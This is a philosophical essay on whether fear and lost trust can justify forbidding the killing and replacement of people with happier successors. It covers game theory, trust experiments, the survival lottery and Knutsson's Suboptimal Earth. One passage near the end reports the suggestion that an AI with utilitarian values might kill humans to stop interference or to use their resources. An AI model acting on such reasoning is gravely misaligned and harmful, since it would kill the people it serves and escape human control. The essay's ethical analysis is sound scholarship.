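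Harsanyi used promise-keeping as his example. An act utilitarian would break a promise whenever doing so did slightly more good than keeping it. One broken promise reduces other people's trust only a little, so this loss will rarely change the act utilitarian's decision. But if everyone knew that people broke promises on these terms, nobody could rely on a promise. People would feel insecure about the future and be less willing to do useful work now for a later reward. Harsanyi called these expectation and incentive effects. He thought that to account for them, we have to ask what would happen if everyone knew in advance which exceptions a moral rule allowed.

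A rule might forbid killing unless a happier person will take the victim's place. A happier person is nearly always possible, so the exception covers almost everybody. It also makes every promise less reliable, because the person who made it might be killed before keeping it. Fear of such a practice may give an official no reason to refrain from any single killing, since no single killing causes that fear. Harsanyi could count the fear and lost trust because he compared whole codes.

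He assumed that people would know the rules because they need to know a rule to comply with it, and because anyone can in principle work out which rules would have the best results. The second reason is rather optimistic about moral codes in general but quite realistic about replacement, where the calculation is just subtracting 400 from 480. A society that openly accepted total utilitarianism could hardly keep this implication secret. Utilitarians disagree, however, about whether moral rules have to be suitable for public knowledge. The philosopher Brad Hooker defends that requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010) against an attack by de Lazari-Radek and Singer.

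In *Acts or rules?*, Hooker lists five reasons why people would do less good if they regularly made decisions by calculating utilities. They may lack information, waste time or make mistakes, and they may also lose one another's trust. Hooker says that if you thought I made every decision this way, you might worry that I would conclude that killing you, robbing you or lying to you would maximise utility. He predicts "widespread insecurity and distrust", because people would expect others to miscalculate through incompetence or bias.

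Most act utilitarians agree with him about this. They hold that the best act is the right one, but advise people to make everyday decisions by following familiar rules, such as not hurting others and not breaking promises. The distrust Hooker describes is therefore a reason against making everyday decisions by calculation, whichever kind of utilitarianism is true.

Replaceability makes the problem worse. In Hooker's example, you could relax if you knew that I was competent and unbiased, provided that killing you would do more harm than good. But if your replacement would be happier, my competence would not reassure you, because I might correctly calculate that I should kill you. Hooker's fifth reason is that people who were reliably impartial in every decision would have to give up their special concern for friends, lovers and family, and so would lose friendship itself. Likewise, someone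 who would accept any happier substitute for you is hardly a friend, and you would be unwise to confide in him.

Neither Harsanyi nor Hooker measured these effects, and their arguments are stronger against a broad permission to kill than against a narrow one. Harsanyi accepted that a good rule about promises might have rare exceptions, such as when keeping a promise would cause excessive hardship. An exception might do little damage to trust if people could predict when it would apply and few expected to encounter it. How much cooperation would suffer depends partly on how likely people are to lose the people they cooperate with.

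### How long a partner will be there

Game theorists study this question with the prisoner's dilemma. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or to cheat, for example by delivering sound goods or shoddy ones. One standard set of payoffs is as follows, with each number showing what you receive:

| | Your partner cooperates | Your partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

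These points are separate from the units of welfare in the replacement example. In a single round, you do better by cheating whatever your partner does. You get 5 points instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner cheats. Your partner can reason the same way, so you both cheat and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 each by cooperating.

If you expect to meet again, each of you can cooperate for as long as the other does and respond to any cheating by cheating in every later round. Let *w* be the weight you give to the next round compared with this one. If you both always cooperate, you can expect

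3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

If you cheat now, you get 5 in this round and 1 in every round after it:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A harsher threat would not lower this threshold, because a cheat can always get at least 1 point a round by continuing to cheat. A weight above 0.5 does not guarantee cooperation either, because two people who expect each other to cheat may go on cheating forever.

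The weight depends on how patient you are and how likely your partner is to be there for the next round. If you value a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now, and there is a 0.95 chance that your partner will be there, the weight is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, well above the threshold. Cooperation is worth about 20.7 points to you and cheating about 10.9. If the chance falls to 0.5, the weight is 0.45. Cooperation is then worth about 5.5 points and cheating about 5.8, so cheating is the better choice. This change requires no fear or dislike, only a lower chance that your partner will still be there.

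By the same calculation, rare replacements would do little harm in this way. With patience of 0.9, cooperation can last if the chance of keeping your partner is at least 0.56. If officials replaced one person in 1,000 each year and a round lasted a year, that chance would be 0.999, and the weight would fall only from 0.9 to 0.899. Officials would have to replace more than four people in ten every round to make cooperation impossible. If you could be replaced too, the chance of both of you surviving would have to be at least 0.56, so with equal and independent risks, each of you would need about a 75 per cent chance.

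Long projects are more fragile. If your partner faces a 5 per cent risk each year, the chance that she will remain in ten years is only about 60 per cent. If two people exchange favours once a decade and would otherwise value the next favour at 0.9 of the present one, this risk would lower that weight to 0.54, just above the threshold. This suggests that replacement would damage lifelong partnerships and large investments long before it stopped people trading at the market.

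How much trust is lost also depends on whether anyone takes over the missing partner's obligations. Banks and governments keep agreements for longer than any employee lives because each new official inherits the last one's commitments. If a newcomer reliably repaid her predecessor's debts, lenders would have much less to lose. Friendships and confidences are harder to hand over, because even if a newcomer learned your secrets from a file, you chose to tell them to someone else.

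### When everyone knows the last round

In the calculation so far, there is always some chance of another round. Suppose instead both players know they will play exactly ten. In the tenth, they have no future dealings to protect, so each does better to cheat. Since both will cheat in the tenth round, cooperating in the ninth cannot earn any cooperation in return, so they cheat then too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. In theory, two selfish players who reason perfectly, and know this about each other, cheat from the start and finish with 10 points each instead of the 30 they could have had by cooperating.

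Real people do not usually behave this way. In 1986 the economists Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published an experiment in which 35 people played 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new anonymous opponent for each game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. In 2018 Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that players tended to settle on cooperating up to a certain round, as long as their partner did. The first betrayal came earlier as players gained experience, so behaviour moved slowly in the direction the theory predicts.

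Bentham thought advance notice made taxes less alarming, and these results matter for whether it could do the same for replacement. If officials told people exactly when they would be replaced, the notice might prevent surprise, but each person's partners would also know when their dealings would end. In theory, people cooperate more when the date is uncertain than when it is known, provided the risk in each round is small. Yet the experiments give reason to doubt that trust would collapse as soon as the date was announced. People might keep their bargains for years, then become less reliable as the date approached. This is a guess, because players in a laboratory go home with their winnings after the last round and have no reason to think about their deaths.

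### A lottery that saves lives

Replacement kills people without making anyone else safer. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris imagined a scheme that would kill some people but lower everyone's chance of dying. Comparing the two helps show how much the reaction against replacement depends on the risk of dying.

Harris imagined that surgeons had perfected organ transplants. Two patients, Y and Z, are dying. One needs a heart, the other needs lungs, and there are no spare organs. They point out that the doctors could save them both by killing one healthy man, A. Y and Z argue that if the doctors refuse, two innocent people will die instead of one, and the doctors will be responsible. They see no reason why they should be the ones to die just because they had the bad luck to have diseased organs.

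Y and Z accept that doctors should not drag passers-by off the street, partly because this would terrify people. They propose a lottery in which everyone has a number. Whenever a transplant could save two or more patients but no organs are available from natural deaths, a computer picks a suitable donor at random, and doctors kill the donor and use the organs. Harris expected people to use a euphemism for the killing, perhaps saying that the donor had been called on to "give life". Patients who had ruined their own health, by smoking for example, would have no claim to anyone's organs.

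The lottery could make people safer. Suppose that in a country of a million people, 500 die each year for lack of an organ, and each donor can save four of them. The lottery would kill 125 people and save all 500. The average person's yearly risk of dying, either for lack of an organ or as a donor, would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 8,000.

Harris anticipated the objection that people would live in dread of being taken at any moment. He answered that the risk of being called might be smaller than the risk of dying on the roads, which most people do not lie awake over. He admitted that seizing unwilling donors would still cause terror and distress, and that overcoming people's abhorrence might take a long period of education or propaganda. But Y and Z would reply that deaths for want of organs are distressing too, and that the lottery would reduce the number of deaths.

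This answer assumes that fear follows the size of the risk. In Bentham's terms, the lottery could reduce danger and still increase alarm. Nozick's example of a stranger who promises to break a man's arm and compensate him also suggests that people react to more than the expected loss. The lottery would require officials to come for people who wanted to live, whereas no one decides that a particular person should die in a car accident. Harris himself doubted that anyone could be certain the system was safe from dishonest programmers. If people suspected it was unsafe, their fear might be reasonable even when the official figures were good.

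Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, objected that the lottery would remove a natural reason for people to look after themselves. A member who loved rich food could overeat without worrying about his heart, since a healthier member might have to supply a new one. Overeating would not make the computer any more likely to choose him, and might even disqualify him as a donor. Singer did not use fear as an argument against the lottery, although he soon gave it an important place in *Practical Ethics*. He sided with Harris against those who objected that the scheme violated the sanctity of life, and he thought that making it voluntary, like a mutual benefit society whose members share the risks and the organs, could avoid any unfairness.

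Harris had tried to prevent this by excluding people who were to blame for their illnesses. Singer replied that nobody could separate them from the rest. Tobacco and alcohol damage several organs, and researchers had also linked sugar, eggs and meat to disease. Driving habits, stressful jobs and dangerous sports would have to count too. The organisers would have to let careless people benefit at the expense of careful ones, or regulate almost everything the members did. Singer imagined that such regulation would create a black market in cakes. He concluded that utilitarians could not justify the lottery, because in the long run it would make people less healthy and lead to more deaths. If the number of patients who needed organs in the invented country rose from 500 to 2,000, the lottery would kill 500 donors a year, as many people as had died without it.

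This is an incentive effect of the kind Harsanyi described. The scheme fails because its members know the rules and change their behaviour, even if they are not afraid of anything. Singer's particular objection does not apply to replacement, since nobody would gain by neglecting his health if poor prospects made him more likely to be killed. People would have reason to look after themselves, but also to hide any illness they could not prevent.

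Harris's answer on fear does not support replacement either. A prudent person might join the lottery to live longer. But replacing one member of the community each year raises everyone's annual risk of death by about 1 in 1,000 and saves nobody. The gain goes to the happier newcomer, so the existing members have no selfish reason to agree. They would have to be impartial enough to care as much about a possible person's happiness as about their own survival.

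### Whom people trust

Psychologists have tested how people respond to someone who accepts killing one person to save several. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) used the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They showed American online workers other people's opinions about the case. One person said that pushing the stranger was right because it was better to save five lives than one, while another said that killing people was just wrong, even if it had good consequences.

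In one study, 144 participants each played a trust game with one of these partners for real money. Each participant decided how much of a small sum to send to the partner. The experimenters multiplied that amount, and the partner decided how much to give back. Participants sent 59 per cent of their money to partners who had refused to push the stranger and 40 per cent to those who would have pushed him. When asked which kind of partner they would prefer, 74 per cent chose the one who refused. In an earlier version with 219 participants and imaginary money, the shares sent were 63 and 40 per cent. Any utilitarian must count this distrust as a loss, because the experimenters multiply only the money that is sent, so the two players have less between them when participants send less.

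People might only have been avoiding someone prepared to use violence, so the researchers asked 101 other participants about a version in which flicking a switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor. The gap narrowed, but participants still sent 67 per cent to partners who rejected the sacrifice and 56 per cent to those who accepted it. In another study, with 292 participants, the researchers described some partners as having found the decision very difficult. Participants judged partners who accepted the sacrifice less harshly if those partners had found the decision difficult, but did not send them significantly more money.

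One explanation is that people listen to someone's moral opinions for clues about how that person will treat them. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested to Crockett that a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, is hard to trust because he might decide to break a rule when dealing with you. Pizarro said in a Newswise release that people look for partners who will stay loyal even when the mathematics does not favour it. This is very close to Hooker's worry.

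The main result has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online replication atlas, records a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. But *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) qualifies the pattern. In this literature, a deontologist is someone who thinks that acts such as killing can be wrong regardless of their results.

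Later work separated two parts of utilitarianism that the trolley cases combine: willingness to harm some people to help others, and equal concern for everyone's welfare. Everett and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, made this distinction in four studies with 2,086 participants. Everett, Colombatto and Crockett then led a much larger experiment on trust in leaders, which ran in 22 countries in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

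Participants read what a leader had said about one of five real controversies. Three were about harming or restricting some people for the general good, such as giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first. The other two were about whether to send medicine or protective equipment wherever it was most needed or keep it for the leader's own country. The 17,591 people in this part of the study gave leaders trust scores on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first three controversies, leaders who took the utilitarian side averaged 3.35, and those who opposed it averaged 4.95. In the other two, utilitarian leaders scored higher, averaging 4.51 compared with 3.98 for those who took the other side.

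In a separate task, 12,638 participants voted for a leader to manage a charitable donation, knowing that the leader could keep some of it. The estimated chance of voting for the utilitarian was 21 per cent after the first kind of controversy and 50 per cent after the second. This result is less secure than the ratings because a second planned analysis did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance, although they found that the first analysis fitted the data better. In addition, nearly half the people who took the voting task failed a comprehension check.

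The total view combines these attitudes. A supporter of replacement accepts killing, which people distrust, out of an impartial concern that extends to people who do not yet exist. None of the experiments shows which attitude would matter more to the neighbours. The distrust could well be greater than in the trolley case, because a replacement rescues nobody, but none of these studies tested reactions to replacing a person with a happier one. The ventilator case is the closest, since it gives priority to patients with more life ahead of them, but it concerns which existing person to save.

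The experiments also compare individuals within a society where most people reject such sacrifices. In the footbridge studies, the minority who would have pushed the stranger showed no consistent preference between partners who would push and partners who would refuse. A community of convinced utilitarians might therefore lose less trust than the averages suggest. But these participants did not trust their fellow utilitarians more, and in the game with imaginary money they expected those who refused to push to give more back.

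More recent research extends the question to artificial advisers, which would matter if a machine were choosing whom to replace. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied what people expect from such systems and how far they trust them. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people think AI is more likely to make utilitarian decisions and trust it less when it does. Medical Economics reports that participants also trusted human advisers more when they kept to moral rules, especially in cases of direct harm. In severe dilemmas, however, people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice, according to a study described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. Even so, people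 can think an adviser capable of moral judgement and still not want it to have power over them.

### The protests in Germany and Austria

An argument for replacement can cause distress even when nobody has acted on it. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer applied the total view to newborns with disabilities. He considered a baby with haemophilia whose parents would have another, healthy child only if the first died. He wrote that the total view implied it would be right to kill the first child if the second would have a happier life and the killing had no bad effects on anyone else. He argued more generally that parents, with their doctors, should be able to decide to end the life of a severely disabled newborn.

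In 1989 Lebenshilfe, a German organisation for people with intellectual disabilities and their families, invited Singer to speak at a symposium in Marburg. Disabled people's groups and other opponents protested. Lebenshilfe withdrew the invitation, and the organisers then cancelled the whole event. At Saarbrücken, protesters whistled and shouted until the philosopher Georg Meggle, who had invited Singer, offered them the chance to explain why Singer should not speak. In 1991 the organisers of an international philosophy symposium on applied ethics at Kirchberg, Austria, cancelled it after similar opposition. Singer had been due to speak there.

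Singer, like Bentham, argued that killing newborns with their parents' consent need not frighten anyone old enough to know about it. None of the adults who protested could have been killed under his proposal. But many of them had been disabled babies, and could see that he was discussing whether people like them should have been allowed to live. They could take this as a judgement on the value of their lives now, even though he said that adults are persons.

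The protests do not show how much fear the argument caused. Some protesters were angry or insulted rather than afraid, and some were also campaigning against genetic technology. Germany and Austria are also not representative of every country, since the Nazis had murdered tens of thousands of disabled people there under the name of euthanasia. But that history gave people a reason to doubt Singer's assurance. The Nazi programme began with children in 1939 and extended to adults within months. Disabled adults would have had to trust future doctors and governments to keep to the limit in order to feel safe under a policy limited to newborns.

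## Does the fear still count when everyone who feels it is replaced?

The people who protested against Singer went on living with what he had said, just as the neighbours in each example went on living with the knowledge that someone had been replaced. The neighbours' fear and caution in later years made a single replacement harmful. When the whole population is replaced, no survivors are left to feel that fear.

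### Replacing everybody

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes a case he calls Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new ones, such as genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future would then contain more total welfare, though perhaps only slightly more, so total utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right. It implies the same in a similar case, Suboptimal Paradise, where the victims already live in a world without any suffering and their successors would have only a little more welfare.

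Knutsson took these cases from earlier writers, reworded them and used them to defend negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have objected that this view would oblige its followers to destroy the world if they could. Many of these critics preferred ordinary utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarianism faces a problem at least as serious, since it permits killing everyone whenever good enough replacements are available. The replacements might even suffer more than we do, as long as their happiness increased by a larger amount. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a version of this problem in 1984, in which the replacements are only as happy as the people they replace. According to Knutsson, academic philosophers have hardly mentioned it since.

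In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams, a British philosopher and well-known critic of utilitarianism, imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who colonise the Earth and judge it necessary to remove us. Williams thought we would be right to side with our own species, however fair and well informed the aliens' decision was. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams compared this to the loyalty people feel to their culture when another group tries to dominate or absorb it. Williams did not think there was any point of view outside human life from which we could be more or less important than the aliens.

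Singer answers Williams's final question, "Which side are you on?", in *Practical Ethics*. He observes that people usually ask this in wars and ethnic conflicts, to make any doubt look like treason. He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever decide that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were the case, he thinks we should do what is right and resist the instinct to side with our species.

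Singer's answer is about preventing misery, while replacement aims to add happiness. Knutsson thinks this difference matters. Killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill, seems to him one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, but he does not think that creating happier beings is enough to justify it. A total utilitarian cannot draw this line, and Singer declined to in a 2023 interview on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast. Cowen said he knew no utilitarians who would fight alongside aliens just because the aliens could be happier on Earth than we are. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. He first described the aliens as wise and as giving full weight to human interests. When Cowen objected that this made them too nice and asked about aliens who simply had less stress and depression than we do, Singer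 still took the aliens' side.

Singer did not mention how frightened people would be of the aliens in the book or in the interview, although fear was the hedonist's reason for giving persons special protection. He may have thought he didn't need to, since aliens who gave full weight to human interests would already have counted our fear. He was also less sure about replacement than these answers suggest. In the preface to *Practical Ethics*, he says the passages on whether a new being can compensate for one that has been killed are among those that left him most uncertain.

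### Knutsson on side effects

In Suboptimal Earth, Knutsson stipulates that killing everyone increases the total welfare of the future, so that total already includes any pain or terror the killing causes. A total utilitarian therefore cannot object that the side effects would be bad enough to make the killing wrong, and can only reply that nobody will ever be in such a situation.

Knutsson considers that reply and discusses several practical consequences of trying to kill everyone, including the loss of other people's cooperation, but he does not discuss the victims' fear. People with unusual goals have strong tactical reasons to compromise with everyone else, because this makes them more likely to achieve at least what matters most to them. That is a good reason to keep the peace with people who could help or hinder you later, but a much weaker one if you can kill them all at once, because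 they could then do neither.

Knutsson also considers whether people would notice that someone was prepared to kill everyone. They might pick up subtle signs that something was wrong with him and be reluctant to work with him, which would make him less able to do good. This resembles Hooker's worry about people who calculate utilities before every decision. Knutsson answers that the killing could still have the best results, and so be right, even if being the kind of person who would do it is usually a disadvantage.

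### Fear before the end and after it

If people know that they are going to die, their fear is as real as any other suffering. A hedonistic utilitarian must count all of it, even if everyone who feels it will soon be dead. A year of dread reduces total happiness by the same amount whether the frightened person dies the following year or forty years later.

After the last death, though, there is no more fear to count. If everyone dies at once without warning, the killing never causes the alarm Bentham describes, because no one survives to hear of it.

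It follows that the survivors' fear counts for less as the number of victims grows, though neither Bentham nor Singer drew this conclusion. In the community of 1,000, each replacement adds 80 units of welfare. The table shows how much each remaining member would have to lose through fear to cancel the gain, ignoring any fear among the newcomers.

| Members replaced | Total gain | Loss per remaining member that would cancel the gain |
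|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 40,000 | 80 |
| 900 | 72,000 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | nobody remains |

When only one person dies, fear cancels the gain from the exchange if it takes three days' happiness from each of the others. When 500 die, it has to take eight years' worth from each. A member has only 400 units of happiness ahead of her, so once 834 people die, the exchange produces a net gain even if fear takes all the happiness the others had left. Fear could then cancel the gain only by making the rest of their lives worse than nothing.

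Bentham's argument relied on the many people whom a crime frightens but does not directly harm. If everyone is a victim, there are no bystanders whose fear could count, and only the victims themselves can be afraid.

Replacing everybody at once is also easier to keep secret. Someone who replaces one woman and wants to avoid frightening her neighbours has to deceive them for as long as they live, while someone who replaces everybody only has to keep the secret until he acts. A sudden and total killing therefore causes the least alarm, and the objection from fear is weakest against the most extreme act. The inhabitants of Suboptimal Paradise, for example, would be happy and unafraid until they died.

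If officials tell people in advance that they will be replaced, people will be afraid, but the announcement causes that fear. Suppose officials announce that they will replace everyone in five years, then change their minds on the last day. People will have been just as afraid during those five years as if the officials had gone ahead. The fear is a reason not to announce such a plan, and not to adopt one that is likely to leak. But on the last day, the officials' decision can't change how afraid people have already been. If each person would otherwise live another 40 years, the officials face the same choice as before between 400 units and 480.

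Fear may even be a utilitarian reason to replace people sooner. If it reduces people's happiness from 10 units a year to 7, and their successors would have 12, then each year of waiting means 5 fewer units of happiness per person, compared with only 2 fewer without the fear.

### A single replacement and a standing practice

A simple formula shows how much fear it would take to make an announced replacement wrong. Think of each person as occupying a place in the population, which a successor takes over. Suppose each successor has 2 units a year more than the person who would otherwise have had that place, for *H* years from the day of the replacement. Before that day there are *w* years of warning, during which fear costs each person *c* units a year. The replacement then adds 2*H* units per place and the fear takes away *c* × *w*, so a one-off replacement of everyone comes out ahead when

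2*H* > *c* × *w*

If *H* is 40, the gain is 80 units per place. To block the replacement, fear would have to take away all 10 units of a person's yearly happiness for eight years. If it took only 3 units a year, the warning would have to last nearly 27 years.

Now suppose that replacement is a standing practice, so that anyone may have to make way for someone happier at any time. The practice also adds 2 units a year to each place, but there are always people who could be next, so the fear never stops. Each place has 12 − *c* units a year, compared with 10 if there were no such practice. It therefore comes out ahead only when

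2 > *c*

The number of years no longer matters, because the gain and the fear both recur every year.

Suppose fear takes away 3 units a year and a one-off replacement comes with five years' warning. The one-off replacement gains 80 units per place and loses 15, for a net gain of 65, or 65,000 for the community of 1,000. The standing practice loses 1 unit per place every year, or 40,000 for the community over 40 years. The same yearly fear is therefore enough to make the standing practice wrong, but far too little to rule out the one-off replacement.

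The result for the practice assumes that the successors would be as afraid as the people they replaced, which they might not be. It also assumes that the improvement stays at 2 units. If each new generation were instead 2 units a year happier than the last, the second generation of successors would have 14 units a year, or 11 after subtracting the 3 lost to fear. That is more than the original 10, so the practice could eventually make up for the fear it caused.

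Fear is a stronger objection when the improvement is small. In Jamieson's version of the problem, the successors are no happier than the people they replace, so any fear would make the exchange a net loss. If the successors had 10.1 units a year instead of 10, the exchange would add only 4 units per place over 40 years, and five years of fear at 1 unit a year would outweigh that. A total utilitarian can therefore use fear to object to replacing everyone for a trivial benefit, as long as people know about the replacement in advance.

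The objection weakens over a longer future. Human children would have taken their parents' places, and successors might keep the same advantage over those children for centuries. Over 1,000 years, an extra 2 units of happiness a year adds up to 2,000 units per place. If fear took away all of a person's happiness for 80 years, the loss would be only 800 units.

### Grief, pain, conflict and doubt

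The formulas include only fear, but replacing people could cause other harms, such as grief. When one person dies, the grief of ten friends might outweigh the gain. Nobody is left to grieve if everyone dies at the same moment, but if the deaths are spread over several years, the last people alive will have lost everyone they knew. People who have been told what is coming may also grieve in advance, especially for their children.

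Pain is easy to add. If dying costs each person *p* units, a one-off replacement comes out ahead when

2*H* > *c* × *w* + *p*

With five years' warning and fear at 3 units a year, the result would change only if *p* were more than 65, meaning that each death was bad enough to outweigh six and a half years of ordinary happiness.

Conflict could do much more harm than worry, because many people given five years' notice would fight, perhaps including some who accepted the moral argument for replacement. Grau discusses the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior beings rather than continue the human line, but allows that self-interest could justify a person in resisting. A war would kill people painfully and might destroy things the successors needed. If the humans had a one in five chance of stopping the replacement, its expected gain would fall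 from 80 units per place to 64, before counting any damage.

As with fear, the planners could largely avoid this harm by acting without warning. Knutsson thinks artificial intelligence is one of the more feasible means of killing everyone, and the one most likely to produce many new sentient beings. He suggests that an AI with roughly utilitarian values might kill people to stop them from interfering with its plans, or to use their resources.

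The planners might also be wrong about how happy the successors would be. Even if nobody felt any fear, a chance of more than one in six that the successors had no feelings at all would eliminate the expected gain. Knutsson finds it plausible that a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI would be best by ordinary utilitarian standards. A failed attempt to replace everyone could prevent vast amounts of happiness or even create vast suffering. These risks may be a better reason than fear for a utilitarian to hold back, because they remain when nobody knows about the plan. But Knutsson adds that someone might one day be confident enough in an AI's values for the killing to be the best option.

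### What happens to lost trust

Replaceability mostly destroys trust between the people who could be replaced. Someone who cannot get a ten-year loan, or who hides her depression from her doctor, is worse off for as long as she lives. These losses belong in *c* along with the fear. They stop when the people die, and they don't occur at all if no one expects the replacement.

A public date for replacing everyone might damage cooperation more than separate dates for each person. In the experiments with ten rounds, players usually cooperated until near the end. If only one person knows she will be gone next year, her partners still have to live with their neighbours afterwards, so they have a reason to protect their reputations by treating her well. Nobody will need a reputation afterwards if everyone will be gone on the same day. Savings and qualifications would also lose much of their value.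 The collapse of effort that Bentham feared could happen within a few years. Farmers might plant only what they expected to eat, and fewer people might be willing to train as nurses or repair bridges.

Some of this damage could outlast the people who caused it. If they neglected farmland and power stations, or wrecked them out of spite, their successors would inherit a poorer world. If each successor lost half a unit a year for 40 years as a result, the gain per place would fall from 80 units to 60. But the damage would be smaller if the successors did not need farmland or power stations, and replacing people without warning would avoid most of it.

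Distrust of those who carried out the replacement could also outlast the victims. The killers would have shown that they were willing to kill anyone whose place a happier being could fill. The newcomers might take this as a warning, and so might any other group deciding whether to make agreements with the killers. Suppose two governments have promised not to harm each other's citizens, and one of them replaces its entire population. The other would be unwise to rely on the promise. This distrust can arise even when all the victims are dead, but only if someone outside the population finds out what happened. In Suboptimal Earth, the only people left to be suspicious are the newcomers and, if they survive, the killers.

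Knutsson also describes an argument, based on ideas of the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, that might apply even if nobody found out. It assumes a decision theory on which you should consider what your choice indicates about the world as well as what it causes. Your choice is evidence about how other beings who reason as you do will choose in similar situations. If you kill everyone for the sake of your own values, you should think it more likely that others elsewhere will do things you would consider terrible for the sake of theirs. One choice is only weak evidence, but a very large universe may contain so many similar beings, with so much at stake, that even a small change in what you expect of them matters a great deal. Killing everyone is then unlikely to be the best choice.

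Unlike fear, this would count against even a perfectly secret killing. But philosophers disagree about whether decisions should take such evidence into account, and Knutsson does not estimate how large the effect would be. Estimating it seems hard without knowing how many such beings exist and what they want.

### What insecurity costs

Nobody has studied people who expected officials to replace them, but some evidence about people who feel unsafe for other reasons may help us estimate *c*. *Caring and sharing* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, uses surveys in which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). In 2019 respondents also said how likely they thought they were to be harmed by violent crime, and how likely they thought a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer would be to return their lost wallet.

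In the analysis of about 123,000 people, those who thought they would very likely get a lost wallet back rated their lives more than three quarters of a point higher, after allowing for income, health and other differences. This was almost twice the difference associated with being unemployed. People who expected to suffer violent crime rated their lives lower, but by a smaller amount. A lack of trust in other people may therefore do more harm in ordinary life than the fear of violence.

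Suppose one point on this scale is worth one unit of welfare a year. Fear like the ordinary fear of crime would then reduce welfare by less than 1 unit, and adding the loss of everyday trust might bring *c* to between 1 and 1.5. Afghanistan is a rough guide to a much worse case. Helliwell and colleagues report that its average rating fell by almost 2.7 points between the 2013 and 2025 reports, to 1.36, the lowest they have recorded. War and poverty also made Afghans' lives worse, so fear cannot account for the whole fall.

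These figures all fall between about 0.5 and 3 units a year. The standing practice breaks even at 2 units, which is inside that range, so this evidence cannot settle whether the practice would do more harm than good. The result is clearer for a one-off replacement, because at 2.7 units a year, people would need almost 30 years' warning before their fear outweighed a gain of 80 units per place.

Treating one point as one unit may understate the loss. Afghanistan's rating started at only about 4, so it fell by roughly two thirds. If fear removed two thirds of the 10 units people have in the example, *c* would be about 6.7. The practice would then clearly be wrong, but blocking a one-off replacement would still take 12 years of warning.

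These figures are only a proxy, partly because they come from surveys and do not show what caused what. Unhappy people may expect more crime, and fewer returned wallets, because they are unhappy. The researchers partly addressed this for wallets by using an experiment in 40 countries that measured how many were actually returned, and life ratings were higher where more came back. They report no similar check for crime. The ratings also measure how people judge their lives as a whole, while a hedonist would want to know how they feel from day to day. The surveys also leave out some of the world's most frightened people, because places such as Sudan and Syria were too dangerous for interviewers.

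The fear itself would also differ from the fear of crime. Most people who worry about crime expect to survive it, and they can lock their doors or move somewhere safer. People who knew the date of their replacement could not expect to survive or protect themselves unless they managed to stop it, and they would fear for everyone they loved as well. Their fear could easily do more than 3 units of harm a year. But Nozick thought that people might get used to living under threat, in which case it could do less. A better estimate would help a utilitarian decide whether to allow a standing practice of replacement, but it would make no difference to someone who planned to replace everyone at once without telling anyone.

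## Can a firm rule against killing help when nobody is left to be afraid?

The classical utilitarian's main argument against killing relies on its bad effects on other people. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, objected that in a particular case these effects may not occur, or the killer may find a way to prevent them, and then the argument no longer applies. Someone who replaced a whole population without warning would prevent nearly all of these effects.

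R. M. Hare gave utilitarians a reason for a firm rule against killing that does not depend on how others react. People are bad at judging whether a killing would be for the best, so they will do better if they keep to the rule. They can misjudge this even when the killing stays secret, or when everyone is replaced and nobody survives to find out.

### Hare's two levels

Hare (1919–2002) taught philosophy at Oxford, and Singer was one of his students. Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, traces Hare's idea of two levels of moral thinking to a book of 1963 and says that Hare developed it fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). In the lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) explained the levels with two imaginary characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In any new situation he sees at once what each act would lead to, imagines himself in the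 place of everyone affected, and chooses the act that is best for all of them taken together. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *1984*, cannot do this, so he follows simple principles learnt from other people.

Hare called the archangel's kind of thinking "critical" and the prole's "intuitive". He thought all of us resemble both characters, to different degrees and at different times. He argued that a person who reasons correctly at the critical level will reach the same judgements as an act utilitarian. Hare counted satisfied preferences rather than felt happiness, but a hedonist can use the two levels just as well.

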